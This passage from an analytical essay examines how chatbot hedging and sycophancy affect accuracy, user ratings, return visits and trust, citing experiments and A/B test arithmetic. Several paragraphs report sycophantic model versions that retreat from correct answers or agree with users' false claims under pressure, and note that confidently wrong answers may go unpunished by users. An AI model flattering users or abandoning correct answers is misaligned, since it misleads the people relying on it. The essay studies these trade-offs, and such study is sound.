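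But the withdrawal isn't direct evidence about hedging. A sycophantic model adjusts its answer to what the user wants to hear, and may sound more or less certain as a result. If a user wrongly insists that the capital of Mauritania is Nouadhibou, the model might reply "You're absolutely right" or retreat from a correct answer with "I may have been mistaken." In the second case, removing the sycophancy would reduce hedging.

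Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar conflict in experiments with GPT-5.4-mini. They tested the model with no special instructions and with three sets of instructions. The "objective" set told it to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The mildly sycophantic set told it to be supportive but let it raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic set told it to agree even when that made its answers less accurate.

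In a test where a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four versions tested were about equally accurate when nobody pressured them.

In one experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions.

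| Rating (1–5) | Objective | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 |

People also found the objective version less respectful than each of the others. Yet they exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others. A company that measured only activity within a conversation would therefore have missed their dissatisfaction. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary model was already very agreeable.

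In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions. A language model graded their final drafts, and quality didn't differ detectably between the four versions, so the one people had liked least in the discussions was no less useful here.

Naveed and Fain call the mismatch an accuracy–approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Participants in the policy discussions didn't choose between true and false answers, and the low ratings may reflect how the objective version disagreed. Naveed and Fain also didn't vary hedging. The least popular version was the one told to maintain its position, which suggests that people don't reward firmness against their own views. Hedging might even have helped by making the disagreement easier to accept.

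### Ratings now, return visits and discovered errors

Ratings given immediately after an answer reflect users' annoyance at a hedge, but usually come too early to reflect its benefit. A user who asks about a visa rule may learn only weeks later, at the airport, that the answer was wrong. The effect of hedging on a company's user metrics can therefore depend on when the company measures them.

In the earlier model of a rater who misses errors, hedging can lower immediate ratings but raise users' later opinion of the product. A hedge lowers the rating by 0.3 points but reduces the penalty for a noticed error by 2 points. Suppose the chatbot is right half the time on the questions where it hedges. If users notice 10% of the errors before they rate the answer, hedging reduces the average penalty by 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 points, less than the 0.3 points it takes off. If they have discovered 40%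 of the errors a month later, it reduces the average penalty by 0.4 points, more than it takes off. These numbers are only illustrative.

Whether people return the following week is closer to what a company cares about, but people return to a chatbot for many reasons, including habit, price and features unrelated to factual questions. Users who never discover its errors have no reason to leave because of them, so return visits could favour a confidently wrong chatbot for a long time, particularly on questions that users can't check. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less keen to use a search engine, but they asked about intentions after a single session and didn't observe whether anyone came back.

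The number of messages a user sends is hard to interpret, because a hedge may prompt a follow-up question out of either interest or frustration. Task success is a better measure where a company can observe it, for example by checking whether code runs or whether a customer contacts support again.

Trust after a discovered error is the measure most likely to favour hedging. In Warren and colleagues' single-answer experiment, high confidence added only a little to the loss of trust, but the effect could grow with repeated use as people learn whether answers in a plain tone are reliable. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that Claude should be honest because it talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where dishonesty that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in later ones. The argument is reasonable, but they don't measure the effect.

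Companies already collect some of the data they would need to study how hedging affects product use. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI measured hallucinations on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The company could check whether people who flag a plainly stated error use ChatGPT less afterwards than people who flag a hedged one. The comparison would be suggestive at best, because the questions a model hedges on tend to differ from those it answers plainly, and the users may differ too.

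An A/B test would avoid this problem if it assigned whole users to one style for several weeks, so that they had time to learn what the hedges meant. It would need to be large. Suppose 80% of users normally return each week and a company wants to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about

16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.002² = 640,000 users.

That is far beyond an academic budget, but two such groups would make up only about 0.13% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A loss of 0.2 percentage points would matter commercially, since it amounts to 2 million people out of a billion.

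### Casual and professional use

The balance also depends on what people use the answer for. Hedges are more valuable to professional users, who discover more errors and lose more from each one. A lawyer who cites a non-existent case can lose a client, and the other side is likely to point out the mistake. Someone settling an argument about a film loses little if the chatbot is wrong and may never find out. Xing makes a similar exception for areas such as medical diagnosis and financial trading, where a hallucination can cost more than the computation needed to avoid it.

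Models may also be wrong more often on professional questions. Sadi and colleagues found an error rate of 57% on specialist questions, many of them medical, and 34% on general ones. The specialist set included questions designed to test whether models repeat common misconceptions, so the gap may not hold for a doctor's ordinary questions.

Mathematicians have a particular reason to want a model to admit failure, since finding the flaw in a plausible proof can take hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes a Stanford professor who spent a year testing OpenAI's models on an unsolved problem. Earlier versions gave wrong answers, but a 2025 model admitted that it couldn't solve it. Models have since become much better at mathematics, but mathematicians still have the same reason to want them to admit when they can't prove something.

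Professional users may object more to needless hedges. A doctor who reads dozens of answers a day has little use for a reminder to consult a doctor, and will soon skip warnings that appear on every answer. A hedge on the one doubtful dose in a list of ten would be far more useful to that reader than a disclaimer at the end.

ChatGPT already lets users adjust its warmth and emoji use, and since August 2026 Plus and Pro subscribers have had a slider for how much thought goes into each answer. OpenAI could add a similar setting for hedging instead of choosing one level for everyone, so that users could have more hedging for medical or legal work and less for casual questions. Users' choices would also be informative, although Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that those who would benefit most from hedges might be the ones who turned them off.
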